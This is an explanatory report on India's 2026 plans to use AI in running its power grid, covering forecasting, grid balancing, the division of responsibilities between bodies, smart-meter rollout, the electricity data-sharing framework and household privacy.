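# India's plan to use AI in running its power grid

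## What the ministers announced and how India's grid is run

India's central government has proposed several uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in the country's power grid. Software would predict electricity demand, solar and wind output, and equipment failures. Most of this software is machine learning, which derives prediction rules from past examples. Ministers set out the proposals on 14 October 2026 at a two-day conference in New Delhi titled "Making the Indian Power Sector AI Enabled". The Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the government's technical and planning body for electricity, organised it with the Central Board of Irrigation and Power and FICCI, a federation of chambers of commerce. The organisers wanted to identify "actionable pathways" for AI across the whole electricity business, according to the official statement carried in Free Press Journal's *India's Power Sector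 Set For AI Push* (2026).

### The speeches

Many Indian reports call Manohar Lal Khattar, the power minister, simply Manohar Lal. He and Pralhad Joshi, the minister for new and renewable energy, addressed the conclave by video. Hindustan Times' *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance* gives the fullest account of their remarks. Shripad Naik, a junior minister in both ministries, spoke to reporters on both days. The Tribune and webindia123's *AI to help deliver uninterrupted electricity to every household* (2026) report what he said. Khattar also spoke of better "grid management", which could cover several of the tasks below.

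| Task | What it involves | Minister |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Estimating how much power customers will draw in the coming hours and days | Khattar |
| Forecasting solar and wind output | Estimating what weather-dependent plants will produce | Khattar, Joshi |
| Balancing in real time | Keeping supply equal to demand from moment to moment | Joshi |
| Using storage well | Choosing when to store electricity and when to release it | Joshi |
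| Finding congestion | Spotting lines and transformers that cannot safely carry all the power that would otherwise flow through them | Joshi |
| Reducing curtailment | Ordering solar and wind plants less often to produce below what they could | Joshi |
| Predictive maintenance | Repairing equipment when data show that failure is becoming likely, rather than on a fixed date or after a breakdown | Khattar, Joshi, Naik |
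| Foreseeing outages and faults | Identifying trouble on the network before customers lose supply | Khattar, Joshi, Naik |

Khattar said a system this large needs "intelligent management" as well as more power plants. Joshi's list was longer and more technical, and much of it concerned getting more out of existing lines and plants. Both men set conditions, including data security, and Joshi's also included human oversight. On the second day, Naik focused on reliability, saying AI could predict transformer failures and shorten recovery after a fault. He added that the government was considering subsidies for batteries.

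The CEA's chairperson, Ghanshyam Prasad, described uses for AI in different parts of the power system, The Tribune reported on 15 October. In power plants, software can check the vibration and temperature of turbines and generators for early signs of failure. On the transmission network, it can detect faults. Distribution companies can use it to find unusual patterns in meter readings, and control rooms can use it to advise operators on demand and congestion. Prasad said the value of AI would depend on whether it improves reliability, cuts distribution losses, makes field engineers safer and helps the grid absorb renewable power, but he gave no figures for any of these.

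Khattar said the government was exploring AI, and Naik said it was examining where AI could help. Press reports on the conclave mention no budget, deadline or order to any utility. The press had not reported an outcome document by early December 2026, although the CEA may have posted one on its website. Officials were more specific. In Business Standard's *Electricity data sharing framework to launch this month* (2026), the power secretary, Pankaj Agarwal, promised a national committee on data governance and a framework for sharing electricity data, and urged the industry to move beyond pilot projects. Prasad said the CEA had formed a team of 54 officers to work on AI.

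The closest thing to a timetable is a CEA framework for digitalising distribution, which the power ministry launched on 19 October, five days after the speeches. Business Standard's *Power ministry launches framework for digitalisation of distribution sector* (2026) describes its five-year sequence. Distribution companies start with digital maps of their networks and with smart meters, which record use at short intervals and send the readings to the utility. Later they move to outage systems that predict where a fault lies and restore supply automatically. Each company is to adopt what suits its network and budget, so two companies could follow the framework and end up with quite different systems.

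### How big the system is

On the same day, the two ministers gave different figures for India's installed capacity, the most power that all its generating plants could produce at once. Khattar said 555 gigawatts (GW) and Naik said 558 GW, probably because their figures came from different dates. The CEA's monthly count on the National Power Portal (2026) was 548.8 GW on 30 June. The total was around 552 GW in July, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Energy Journey* (2026), and about 560 GW in October, according to IANS's *India's installed power capacity rises to 560 GW* (2026). Given that growth, 555 GW fits the end of August and 558 GW the end of September.

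The same goes for non-fossil capacity, which Joshi put at over 305 GW and Naik at 308 GW. pv magazine's *Overcapacity in modules, underdeveloped upstream* (2026) gives 296 GW of renewable capacity, including large dams, for August. Adding India's 8.78 GW of nuclear power gives Joshi's figure almost exactly. According to one report, Naik called the 308 GW "renewable" capacity, but it can only be the wider non-fossil total. Installed capacity had reached about 563 GW by late November, according to Business Today's *Power sector offers Rs 200 lakh crore investment opportunity*, so any of these figures should be given with its month.

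The reports disagree more seriously about the long-term capacity target. Hindustan Times quoted Khattar as saying that the goal was to quadruple generating capacity by 2047. Business Standard, reporting the same video message, gave the year as 2037, with the non-fossil share rising to 84 per cent and consumption per person tripling to 4,380 units (kilowatt-hours). The 2047 date is more plausible. Four times 555 GW is 2,220 GW, and the government projects only 874 GW for 2031-32, according to ANI's *India Power Supply Adequate, Capacity Hits 548.86 GW* (2026). Reaching 2,220 GW by 2037 would then mean adding around 270 GW a year for five years, when the record addition planned for 2026-27 is 70 GW. Spread over the two decades to 2047, the increase from 555 GW would average roughly 80 GW a year. The consumption figure also fits 2047 better, since the draft national policy described in Construction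 World's *Draft National Electricity Policy Aims To Strengthen Distribution* has a target of more than 4,000 units a head by that year.

The highest demand India has met was 270.8 GW, on 21 May 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *India's Peak Electricity Demand Soars To 270.8 GW* (2026). That is about half of installed capacity, but the other half can't be counted as spare, because capacity is the most a plant can deliver at one instant, not the energy it delivers over time. Energy is output multiplied by time, so a 1 GW plant running at full output for a day delivers 24 gigawatt-hours, while a 1 GW solar plant that averages a fifth of its capacity over day and night delivers less than 5.

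Non-fossil plants made up more than half of India's generating capacity by March 2026 but supplied only 29.2 per cent of its electricity in the year to that month, according to Construction World's *India Third Globally In Renewable Energy Capacity*. Some of the gap arose because developers added 55.3 GW of these plants during the year, and the newest had run for only a few months. Most of it arose because solar, wind and hydro plants generate little or nothing at night, in still air or when rivers are dry. In October 2026, this left the country with surplus power during sunny hours but barely able to meet demand on some evenings, Agarwal said that November in Business Standard's *Power sector needs ₹200 trillion investment by 2047* (2026). A weak monsoon and heat had pushed demand up by between 12 and 39 per cent in several states. A good forecast could have shown operators earlier how much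 supply to hold back for those evenings, but it would not have generated any more electricity.

### Balance, frequency and the 15-minute schedule

Wires store practically no energy, so power plants and storage must supply what customers draw, second by second. India's grid runs on alternating current, which nominally completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). Conventional generators across the country have heavy rotors that turn in step with that cycle. When customers draw more than the plants supply, the difference comes from the rotors' energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the grid. When supply exceeds demand, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises. The frequency, which can be measured at any wall socket, therefore shows whether supply and demand are in balance across the whole country.

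How fast the frequency moves depends on inertia, the resistance that rotating machines offer to a change of speed. In the first moments after a plant fails, the frequency falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is 50 Hz, ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy of motion in all the connected machines. Suppose 200 GW of machines are running and each stores five seconds' worth of its full output, so that E is 1,000 gigawatt-seconds. Losing 1 GW then makes the frequency drop by 0.025 Hz every second. After two seconds it stands at 49.95 Hz, the lower edge of the band that an expert committee recommended to India's central regulator in CERC's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Grid Code, 2022* (2022). Solar panels have no rotors. Unless engineers add equipment to imitate inertia, a grid that replaces turbines with panels has less of it, and its frequency moves faster.

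Reserves stop the fall in frequency, and the CERC's Grid Code of 2023 distinguishes them by how they are activated. Primary reserve responds at once through governors, devices on each generator that raise output when frequency drops. A governor's "droop" setting is the percentage fall in frequency that would take the generator from no load to full load. A droop of 5 per cent is 2.5 Hz, so a fall of 0.05 Hz raises output by 2 per cent of full load. If plants totalling 50 GW respond in this way and have room to raise their output, they replace the missing 1 GW. Secondary reserve follows when selected plants receive a control signal, and tertiary reserve covers larger contingencies and frees the secondary reserve for the next one. These reserves respond without a forecast, but operators use forecasts beforehand to decide which plants to have running and how much reserve to keep.

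They make those decisions for 15-minute time blocks, 96 a day, starting at midnight. For each block, every plant has a schedule of the power it will deliver, and every buyer has a schedule of the power it will draw. Operators call on available plants in merit order, from the lowest energy charge to the highest, as far as plant and line limits allow. Meters record the actual flow, and the parties later settle any difference from the schedule, called the deviation, in money.

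If a distribution company schedules 1,000 megawatts (MW) for the block from 18:00 to 18:15, it is due to draw 250 megawatt-hours (MWh). If its meters record 260 MWh, it has drawn 1,040 MW on average, a deviation of 4 per cent, and another company's plant or the reserves have covered the difference. A better demand forecast reduces this deviation, and meter readings show every 15 minutes how accurate the forecast was, which is one reason forecasting is a sensible place to start with machine learning. Because deviation is averaged over the block, a company can draw too much for seven minutes and too little for the next eight, and finish with no deviation despite having disturbed the frequency twice.

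### Who runs the grid, and who can give orders

No single body could carry out the ministers' list, because the tasks fall to different organisations under different governments.

| Body | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | Plans the system, sets technical standards, advises | Union government |
| Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (CERC) | Writes the Grid Code and regulates supply between states | Statutory regulator under Union law |
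| Grid India | Operates the national grid in real time through the national and regional load despatch centres, the control rooms that schedule and balance power | Union government |
| POWERGRID | Owns and maintains much of the high-voltage transmission network | Union government |
| State load despatch centres | Schedule and balance power within each state | State governments |
| Distribution companies (discoms) | Deliver power to homes and businesses and bill them | Mostly state governments; some private owners |
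| State regulators | Regulate discoms, including their tariffs | Statutory regulators, one to a state in most cases |

*The Electricity Act 2003* (2003) divides responsibility for electricity between the Union and state governments. The Union government is responsible for its own generating companies, supply between states, and the national and regional despatch centres. The state government is responsible "in any other case". The Ministry of Power (2005) issued rules that put the national centre, in New Delhi with a backup in Kolkata, above the regional ones.

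In live operation, states must follow instructions from the regional centres. If a regional centre tells a state to draw less power, the state must comply first and take any dispute to CERC afterwards, under the section of the Act that the Puducherry Electricity Department reproduces. The government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that CERC can fine those who refuse. Power Line's *CERC notifies CERC (Indian Electricity Grid Code) Regulations, 2023* (2023) lists state despatch centres among those also bound by the Grid Code.

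The code requires each discom to estimate its own demand using "trend method, time series, econometric methods or any state of the art methods", so a discom may use machine learning or keep using a spreadsheet. The Union government controls POWERGRID and Grid India, so it can have POWERGRID monitor its transformers in a new way or Grid India try a new forecast. But it cannot simply order a discom that belongs to Tamil Nadu or Uttar Pradesh to do the same, and discoms forecast most of the demand and own the local lines whose failure customers notice.

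The Union government instead has financial leverage. In 2021 it launched the Revamped Distribution Sector Scheme, with an outlay of about ₹3.03 lakh crore (₹3.03 trillion), according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Power Sector* (2026). Power Line's *Discom Digitalisation* (2026) explains that the scheme ties central support to results such as smart metering and lower losses. Progress has been slow, and Business Standard's *AI, data centre load to figure in power ministry's revised demand outlook* reports that a parliamentary committee found only 37.2 per cent of the scheme's loss-reduction works physically complete and asked for an urgent review of their quality. Khattar's tone with the states fits this division of powers. When he met their power ministers in late November 2026, he stressed that they needed to install smart meters and urged them to have government departments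 pay their electricity bills on time.

### What "AI" refers to

Speakers at these events use "AI" to mean at least three different technologies, and a buyer or an inspector has to test each one differently.

Machine-learning prediction is the most common type of AI on the ministers' list. An engineer collects past cases, for example several years of demand with the temperature, hour and day of the week for each time block. The software adjusts the numbers in a formula until the formula's estimates are close to what happened, and the engineer then tests it on days left out of that data. The output is a quantity, such as demand of 1,040 MW at six o'clock, or a probability, such as a raised chance that a certain transformer will fail this month. Anyone who keeps the forecasts can later check them against meter readings or the repair log.

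Language-model assistants produce text, as public chatbots do. In a control room, one might look up a procedure, summarise a night's alarms or draft an incident report. Asianet Newsable's *AI, ML to build consumer-centric power networks* quotes a power ministry release that calls this "GenAI-based decision support". These assistants can write fluent but false sentences, which a score for average error would not reveal, so someone who knows the plant has to check their answers against the documents.

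Automatic control operates equipment without a person approving each step. Much of it is decades old and involves no learning, such as the governors that keep the grid's frequency steady. The "auto-restoration" in the CEA's distribution framework is also automatic control, because after a fault the system operates switches to restore supply by another route. The framework combines this with machine learning that predicts where the fault is. An engineer who sees a poor prediction on a screen loses some time, but a system that operates switches based on it can energise a line on which people are working. Prasad's "decision-support systems" leave the action to the operator.

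### Announcements before October 2026

The conclave followed a year of similar events. Grid India made a public statement about AI in September 2025. The power ministry held a national conference on AI in distribution in New Delhi on 6 and 7 December 2025. Khattar's list there already included predictive maintenance and automated outage prediction, along with theft detection, smart-meter analysis and "digital twins" (computer models that mirror a real network).

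A call for innovations drew 195 entries, of which a jury considered 51, according to Millennium Post's *AI, machine learning based applications to play pivotal role*. The winning discoms worked on routine problems. Tamil Nadu's entry analysed smart-meter data to protect revenue. MP East, a discom from Madhya Pradesh, won for accurate consumer indexing, which means knowing which part of the network each customer is connected to. A utility needs this to tell where it is losing power. A jury prize is some evidence that a tool exists and that its makers can explain it, but it is weak evidence of savings, and the ministry's account of the winners includes no savings.

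At the same conference, the India Smart Grid Forum, an industry body, released a handbook of 174 uses of new technology in electric utilities. About a quarter of them, 45, came from Indian utilities, according to The Statesman. The handbook also covers robotics and virtual and augmented reality, so not all 174 are uses of AI.

In February 2026 the ministry had a pavilion at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, under the theme "From Megawatts to Megabytes". The exhibits included PG-AMRIT, POWERGRID's platform for looking after its transmission equipment, and eAabhas, an early-warning system that forecasts floods and monitors dams and barrages in real time through networked sensors, according to Energetica India's *Power Minister Manohar Lal Inaugurates Ministry of Power Pavilion* (2026). Floods matter to the power sector because India had 57 GW of hydroelectric capacity in July 2026 (Renewable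 Watch, *India crosses 300 GW non-fossil fuel power capacity*, 2026). Dam operators who expect a surge of water can lower the reservoir in advance and warn people downstream. Energetica India does not report how many hours of warning eAabhas gives or how often it is wrong.

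## Collecting and sharing the data

For every task on the ministers' list, the software must learn from past cases that someone has recorded and is willing to share. Five kinds of data matter most.

| Data | What they record | How often they arrive | Who holds them | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room telemetry | Power flows, voltages and switch positions at plants and substations | Every few seconds | Load despatch centres; discoms for their own networks | Balancing, congestion, demand forecasts for the next few hours |
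| Smart-meter readings | Each customer's energy use and voltage, and events such as a loss of supply | Recorded every 15 minutes or more often, but sometimes sent hours later | Discoms and the contractors who run the meters | Local demand forecasts, theft, outages |
| Maintenance records | Inspections, test results, faults and repairs | After each visit | The equipment's owner, such as a generating company, POWERGRID or a discom | Predictive maintenance |
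| Network maps | Where equipment stands and which customers each transformer supplies | When staff change the network and remember to update the map | The network's owner | Outages, local overloads |
| Weather | Temperature, cloud, wind and rain, both observed and forecast | Every few minutes to every few hours | The India Meteorological Department, private forecasters, solar and wind plants | Forecasts of demand and of solar and wind output |

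A state despatch centre that wants to forecast demand already has years of demand totals, and each year adds 35,040 examples, one for every time block. Engineers who want to predict equipment failures have far fewer examples. If 20 of a company's 1,000 transformers fail in a year, the engineers gain 20 examples, and fewer useful ones if the repair crews did not write down the cause. *Getting AI into infrastructure* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes operating histories scattered across sensors, software, spreadsheets and paper.

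Operators also have less data on the parts of the network closer to customers. They have instruments on feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation into a neighbourhood, and on a growing number of the transformers that lower the voltage for a street or village. Poddar, who runs WorkOnGrid, writes in *How AI-first smart meter operations centres cut outage times* that the smart meter is the only sensor beyond the transformer. WorkOnGrid has a commercial interest in the problem, but the technical point is sound.

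A meter sends its readings over a radio or mobile network to a head-end system, the software that collects data from one supplier's meters. Another program checks and stores the readings and passes them to billing. A single discom may run three to five head-end systems, Poddar writes, so an engineer who wants last night's load on one street may have to assemble it from several places. A reading that arrives six hours late is still good for training a demand forecast, but operators cannot use it to balance the grid.

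The Confederation of Indian Industry, a business lobby, polled participants in its smart-meter conference in 2025. About 57 per cent said it was difficult to fit meters to old utility systems, and 53 per cent cited unreliable connections, according to Mint's *India's smart meter plan hit by infrastructure, awareness hurdles, says CII survey*. The respondents probably know where the meters give trouble, though they are not a random sample of the industry.

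### Why a meter needs the right transformer

Suppose transformers A and B stand on neighbouring streets. Each supplies 50 homes, and between seven and eight in the evening every home uses 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The wires on each street lose another 5 kWh, so the meter on each transformer reads 105 kWh. But a clerk has listed ten of A's homes under B in the discom's records.

| | Transformer A | Transformer B |
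|---|---|---|
| Energy delivered | 105 kWh | 105 kWh |
| Homes really connected | 50 | 50 |
| Homes on record | 40 | 60 |
| Customers' use on record | 80 kWh | 120 kWh |
| Apparent loss | 25 kWh (24 per cent) | −15 kWh (−14 per cent) |
| True loss | 5 kWh (5 per cent) | 5 kWh (5 per cent) |

A theft-detection program subtracts the customers' readings from the transformer's. Here it flags A, so inspectors search a street where nobody is stealing. B's customers appear to use more than their transformer delivers, so if someone on B's street stole 20 kWh in that hour, the records would show an ordinary loss of 5 kWh.

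The same mistake can mislead software that forecasts transformer failures. Where a transformer has no meter of its own, engineers can estimate its load by adding up its customers' readings. Suppose transformers A and B can each safely carry 100 kilowatts and are both slightly overloaded at 105, but the records put A at 80 and B at 120. If A burns out and B survives, software trained on this case will associate failure with light loads. Collecting more readings would not help, because every reading is accurate and the error is in the list that matches meters to transformers.

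Discoms can find such errors by sending a crew to trace the wires on foot. A negative loss like B's also warns of an error, without extra work. Voltages tend to rise and fall together in homes that share a transformer, so software can compare them and find meters that match a different group from the one they are listed under. MP East won its December 2025 prize for consumer indexing by getting this list right, and most local uses of machine learning depend on it.

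### How many smart meters India has

Business Standard reports that homes and businesses had about 7.9 crore smart meters in November 2026 (one crore is 10 million). The government has sanctioned 20.33 crore under the Revamped Distribution Sector Scheme and wants them in place by March 2028. The two figures probably do not cover the same meters, so the 39 per cent they imply is probably not the scheme's actual progress. Poddar gave a national total of 7.24 crore earlier in the year, of which 5.73 crore came under the scheme, or 28 per cent of its target. The Daily Jagran's *India's Smart Metering Push Is Moving Beyond Installation To Intelligent Power Distribution* dates the 7.24 crore to 30 June and compares it with a wider national target of 25 crore.

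The rollout is very unlikely to meet the deadline. Contractors installed roughly 29 lakh meters a month (one lakh is 100,000) under the scheme between July 2025, when Mint reported a total of 2.41 crore, and the middle of 2026. From the end of June to November, the national total grew by only about 15 lakh a month. Reaching 20.33 crore by March 2028 would take nearly 80 lakh a month. Even at the earlier pace, the country would have about 12.5 crore by then.

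Slow procurement explains some of the shortfall, and public resistance explains much of the rest. Most of the planned meters are prepaid, so a household can lose its supply when its balance runs out. In April 2026 the power minister told the Lok Sabha that prepaid meters were not compulsory. Poddar describes protests from Bihar to Goa. In Gujarat, where customers complained of inflated bills, contractors had installed about 39 lakh of the more than 1.6 crore meters sanctioned. The government had already moved the deadline from March 2026.

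Machine learning depends on where the meters are as well as how many there are. If only 40 of the 50 homes on a transformer have smart meters, the discom has to estimate the other ten to calculate the transformer's load. A discom that finishes one feeder before starting the next therefore gets usable data sooner than one that spreads the same number of meters across a city. Under the Ministry of Power's *RDSS Guidelines* (2023), the scheme also pays for meters that send readings from transformers and feeders. Chatterjee says the plan includes more than 52 lakh transformer meters and about 2.1 lakh feeder meters. A transformer meter measures the whole load directly, even where half the households have refused a smart meter.

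### What discoms do with the readings

The best evidence on how discoms use their meters comes from a study released in December 2026 by the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), a research institute in New Delhi, and Prayas (Energy Group), a research and advocacy group in Pune. The study covered consumers and ten discoms in nine states, in places where smart meters had been running for at least six months by April 2025. Business Standard reported the findings.

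The share of bills based on actual readings rather than estimates rose from 75 to 99 per cent in Assam, from 93 to 99 per cent in south Bihar and from 92 to 98 per cent in western Madhya Pradesh. The share of bills sent out within 35 days rose in three of the four discoms the researchers compared. In the fourth, the Dakshinanchal discom in Uttar Pradesh, it fell from 92 to 89 per cent because of operational problems just after installation. About 4 to 5 per cent of consumers paid higher fixed charges because the new meters recorded peak use above the load they had signed up for.

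Customers with smart meters also owed less than before, roughly half as much in western Madhya Pradesh and about a third less in Assam. These are changes over time, so a debt-collection drive in the same months could explain part of the fall. The billing result is more reliable, because a meter that sends its readings automatically removes the usual reason for estimating a bill.

The network benefited much less. Most of the discoms used the readings mainly to detect theft and tampering. The eastern discom in Andhra Pradesh was using them on a large scale to monitor transformers and manage outages, and Maharashtra's state discom and the two in Bihar were testing such uses. "Most discoms still haven't used the data they hold to better their networks," said Dhruvak Aggarwal of CEEW, one of the study's authors. The researchers picked places where the meters had been running for a while, so discoms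 that received theirs later are unlikely to be further ahead.

Theft detection is a natural place to start because it brings in money at once and a tampering alarm needs only one customer's meter, whereas monitoring a transformer requires adding up the readings of all the customers it serves. Discom officials gave other reasons too: consumer records were incomplete, billing systems were not yet connected to meter data, and staff moved jobs often. Some discoms also had limited access to their own raw readings because a service provider held them. A discom can address access to readings in its contracts, ideally before signing them.

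Officials from state utilities had made a similar admission at an industry event in January 2026, according to Down To Earth's *Smart meters promise power sector turnaround*. They said even advanced utilities used less than a quarter of their meter data, largely because they had no dedicated analysts. That fraction is an impression, since there is no agreed way to measure it. At the same event, an official from Bihar said more than 84 lakh prepaid smart meters had helped turn a loss of about ₹300 crore in 2020-21 into a profit of over ₹2,000 crore in 2024-25. Bihar had also audited where its energy went, so the improvement also depended on people following up the readings.

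*From Meters to Machine Learning* (Subramaniam, 2026) surveyed utilities in Tamil Nadu and Odisha for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It found that the results of using AI at scale will depend on strong digital infrastructure, data that different systems can exchange, and skilled people inside the utility. The choice of states is useful because the state owns Tamil Nadu's discom, while Tata Power, a private company, holds the majority of Odisha's. The finding fits what officials told CEEW and Prayas about unconnected systems and staff turnover. A survey can identify what utilities lack, but showing how much they gain by fixing these problems would require measurements from before and after the changes.

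CEEW and Prayas recommended that the government judge the metering scheme by its results for consumers and discoms rather than by the number of meters installed. That would be sensible, because a discom can meet an installation target without ever looking at the data the meters collect.

### The CEA's sequence for discoms

The CEA's Unified Framework for Digitalisation of October 2026 sets out a five-year plan for discoms, from digital maps and smart meters to automatic outage management. It also covers remote monitoring and switching, and managing rooftop solar panels, batteries and other small resources on the local network.

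The order of the steps makes technical sense. When several meters stop reporting, outage software looks for the piece of equipment they share, which it can't identify without a correct map. Automatic restoration belongs at the end because a wrong estimate then moves real switches. But each discom chooses what to adopt, partly based on "demonstrable business benefits", Business Standard reports, so a discom could stop after the maps and meters and still follow the framework.

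One of the framework's aims is a number that outsiders can check. It is to bring aggregate technical and commercial losses, the standard Indian measure of a discom's leakage, below 10 per cent. The measure combines energy that a discom supplies but never bills with bills that it never collects:

loss = 1 − (billing efficiency × collection efficiency)

Billing efficiency is the share of supplied energy that is billed, and collection efficiency is the share of the billed amount that customers pay. In 2024-25 the national figures were 87.59 per cent and 97 per cent, according to The Daily Jagran. Multiplying them gives 84.96 per cent, so losses were 15.04 per cent, down from 21.91 per cent in 2020-21.

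Collecting every unpaid bill wouldn't close the remaining gap, because losses would still be 12.4 per cent. To close it with collection at 97 per cent, discoms would have to bill 92.8 per cent of their energy, over five percentage points more than in 2024-25. Some of the unbilled energy is stolen or wrongly metered, which better data can expose. The rest is lost as heat in wires and transformers, and reducing that loss usually takes better equipment, shorter low-voltage lines or a more even spread of load.

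Smart meters cannot explain most of the improvement up to 2024-25, because more than half of the meters the scheme had in mid-2026 were installed after July 2025. Network upgrades and separating farm supply from other supply also helped. There will be better evidence of the meters' effect if losses now fall faster in areas where discoms have installed and correctly linked them than in similar areas without them.

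### The India Energy Stack

Even a discom with good records may store them in a form that nobody else's software can read. To address this, the power ministry announced a task force in June 2025 to design the India Energy Stack, a set of common digital standards and services for the electricity industry. Khattar compared the project with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, and UPI, the payment system that lets customers of different banks pay each other instantly.

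The stack would give each consumer, asset and transaction a unique identifier, according to The Hans India's *Govt sets up task force to roll out India Energy Stack*. Programs would exchange data through open application programming interfaces (APIs), published rules for how one program requests data from another. Consumers would have to consent before a company could use their data. With consent, a household could compare suppliers' offers or join a scheme that pays it to use less power at peak times, and a household with solar panels could sell its surplus more easily, the ministry said in PSU Watch's *India Energy Stack (IES) taskforce releases Version 0.3 strategy, architecture documents*.

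Unique identifiers would solve part of the problem of transformers A and B. If the maintenance log and the meter database use the same number for a transformer, an engineer can match its repairs to its load. But somebody still has to find out which transformer each house is wired to and record it.

The ministry planned a 12-month trial with selected utilities, according to Business Standard's *Power ministry launches task force to develop India energy stack platform* (2025). As part of it, discoms in Mumbai, Gujarat and Delhi were to pilot a "Utility Intelligence Platform", an analysis tool built on the stack. The schedule seems to have slipped. In February 2026 Power Line listed pilot demonstrations as planned for 2026-27, and in July its *Digitalised Distribution* (2026) still called the stack "proposed". A national rollout is to follow the pilots.

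### The data-sharing framework

Companies outside a utility have difficulty getting any data at all. At the October conclave, Agarwal, the power secretary, said that each time a start-up requested data, officials considered whether to share it, what to share and how much, Financial Express reported. The National Electricity Data Sharing Framework is meant to replace this case-by-case approach with general rules. The power ministry published a draft on 22 June 2026 and took comments until 21 July.

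The draft divides data by who may see it. *Breaking Data Silos* (Power Line, 2026) and *Power ministry proposes national electricity data-sharing framework* (Keshari) give examples.

| Access | Examples |
|---|---|
| Public | Installed capacity, renewable energy totals, each state's generation mix, yearly energy balances, market prices and volumes |
| Registered users who have proved their identity | Operating data for individual feeders, outage data, smart-meter readings without names, detailed studies of how power flows through the network |
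| Outside the framework | Sensitive real-time telemetry, cyber-defence procedures, data on defence sites, weak points in transmission corridors, bids on power exchanges before the market clears |

The draft lists 66 public datasets, a number that most coverage has mentioned. The public examples are mostly totals and summaries, so the number is a poor guide to what the framework would do for AI. These datasets would help a researcher compare the growth of solar power between states, but a developer trying to predict which feeder will overload on a given day needs the feeder readings and outage records that only registered users can get.

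Registered users would receive data through an API or inside a secure data environment, where they could analyse the records without taking them away. Public data would be free to view, although owners could charge for bulk downloads and commercial API use. Universities could pay less or nothing, and government agencies would pay nothing. Indian AI developers and start-ups would get preferential access. The draft also proposes a National Electricity Data Portal, where users could search for data from many organisations, and a National Electricity Data Centre to run it. Each organisation would still own its data.

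The draft framework's deadlines cover the catalogue of datasets, not the release of the data itself. Within 12 months, an organisation that adopts the framework is to publish metadata for all its datasets, describing what each contains, where it came from and how often it changes. Within 18 months, the descriptions of its public datasets are to be searchable on the national portal. After that, the organisation is to update the catalogue every six months and add new datasets within 90 working days. It could meet all these deadlines without giving a start-up any of the feeder readings it had requested, although the draft gives dissatisfied applicants a two-level complaints process.

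Agarwal had promised an October launch, and the ministry circulated the final framework on 22 October 2026, according to *Regulatory Watch* (2026), a summary of new rules by the law firm AZB & Partners. The main change is that a National Electricity Data Division inside the CEA replaces the separate data centre. The CEA's chairman also heads the governance committee, which Agarwal had said would include public and private industry. The draft already had the CEA setting data formats, so the final version concentrates a good deal of authority there, but it also means the ministry doesn't have to build and staff a new body.

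The final text lets organisations choose whether to appoint data governance officers, who would classify their data and handle requests. It is unclear whether this is a change, because Keshari said the draft required the appointment, while Power Line said it was optional. The final text still divides data into public and access-controlled categories. AZB & Partners do not mention the 66 datasets or the 12- and 18-month deadlines, so it is safer to attribute those to the draft.

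Adoption is still voluntary. Vikas Gaba of the consultancy KPMG defended that choice when the draft came out, telling Keshari that the government could not immediately require every organisation to share data, and that quality and access would improve as more joined. The division of powers over electricity supports his argument, since state governments own most discoms and would probably resist an order from Delhi. Starting with volunteers also gives the CEA time to learn which data formats work before hundreds of organisations depend on them. Regulators can let companies recover reasonable costs through tariffs, which removes one reason for not joining.

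The organisations with the most useful data may decline to share it. Mishra, in *India’s draft power data framework aims to make electricity sector data public*, asks whether state utilities and private companies will take part consistently, and Power Line warns that the data will stay fragmented if large holders withhold it. A discom with heavy losses and frequent outages has an obvious reason not to publish the details. If mainly well-run discoms join, developers will train their software on data from well-kept networks and then sell it to discoms whose networks are quite different.

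The objection seems stronger over the long run, but Gaba's argument is good for the first year or two. The Union government could start with voluntary sharing and later make it a condition of grants, as it already does with smart metering. Meanwhile, the number of discoms that publish a catalogue and the time registered users wait for feeder data would show whether voluntary adoption is working.

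### Privacy of household data

Readings taken every 15 minutes can show when people in a home get up, when they go to work and which weeks they spend away. A discom that follows the framework must therefore de-identify any data that could identify a person before sharing it. The draft allows several methods. Pseudonymisation and tokenisation replace a name or account number with a code. Aggregation combines many homes into one total. Anonymisation aims to make it impossible to trace a record back to anyone.

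Replacing a customer's name is often not enough to hide their identity. Someone who knows which two weeks a neighbour spent on holiday could look for the one meter on the street that recorded a drop in use on those dates, and then see the neighbour's electricity use for the rest of the year. The electronics and IT ministry's handbook on data for AI training, launched on 31 October 2026, acknowledges that removing direct identifiers does not always make data anonymous, according to EdexLive's *MeitY unveils DEPA framework for AI training*. The handbook proposes that developers send their models to a secure environment where the data are held, so that the raw records never leave. It also proposes differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person.

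How much detail a discom needs to share depends on the task. A developer can predict whether a transformer will overload by using the combined load of the 50 homes it serves, which hides each household's use fairly well. Finding a tampered meter requires individual readings, but the discom can do that work itself. An official should be suspicious of a request for named or household-level data to forecast a city's demand, because totals by feeder are usually enough.

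The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies whether or not a discom adopts the framework. It generally requires an organisation to have a person's consent, or another lawful ground listed in the Act, before processing their personal data digitally, and it allows fines of up to ₹250 crore for failing to protect that data. The draft National Electricity Policy would also require power-sector data to be stored in India, according to The Tribune's *Govt releases draft National Electricity Policy 2026*. Local storage would make it easier for Indian authorities to enforce these rules, but it would not stop a registered user in India from working out whose meter a set of readings came from.

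## Forecasting electricity demand

Khattar told the October conclave that with AI "we can accurately forecast electricity demand", according to Hindustan Times. How accurate a forecast can be depends mostly on how far ahead it is made. Demand an hour from now will be close to demand now. Tomorrow's demand depends on tomorrow's weather, which meteorologists predict fairly well, but next summer's peak depends on weather that nobody can predict yet. A forecaster therefore starts with the decision the forecast is for, because that determines how far ahead to forecast.

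| Horizon | Decisions that need it | Best guides |
|---|---|---|
| Next few hours | Changing plants' output, last-minute trading | Load in the latest time blocks, current weather |
| Next day | Choosing which plants to run, buying power for the day | Weather forecast, day of the week, holidays, load on recent days |
| Next month to next year | Maintenance dates, coal stocks, seasonal contracts | Past seasons, recent growth |
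| Next five to ten years | Building plants and lines | Economic growth, new appliances, large projects |

### Assembling the data

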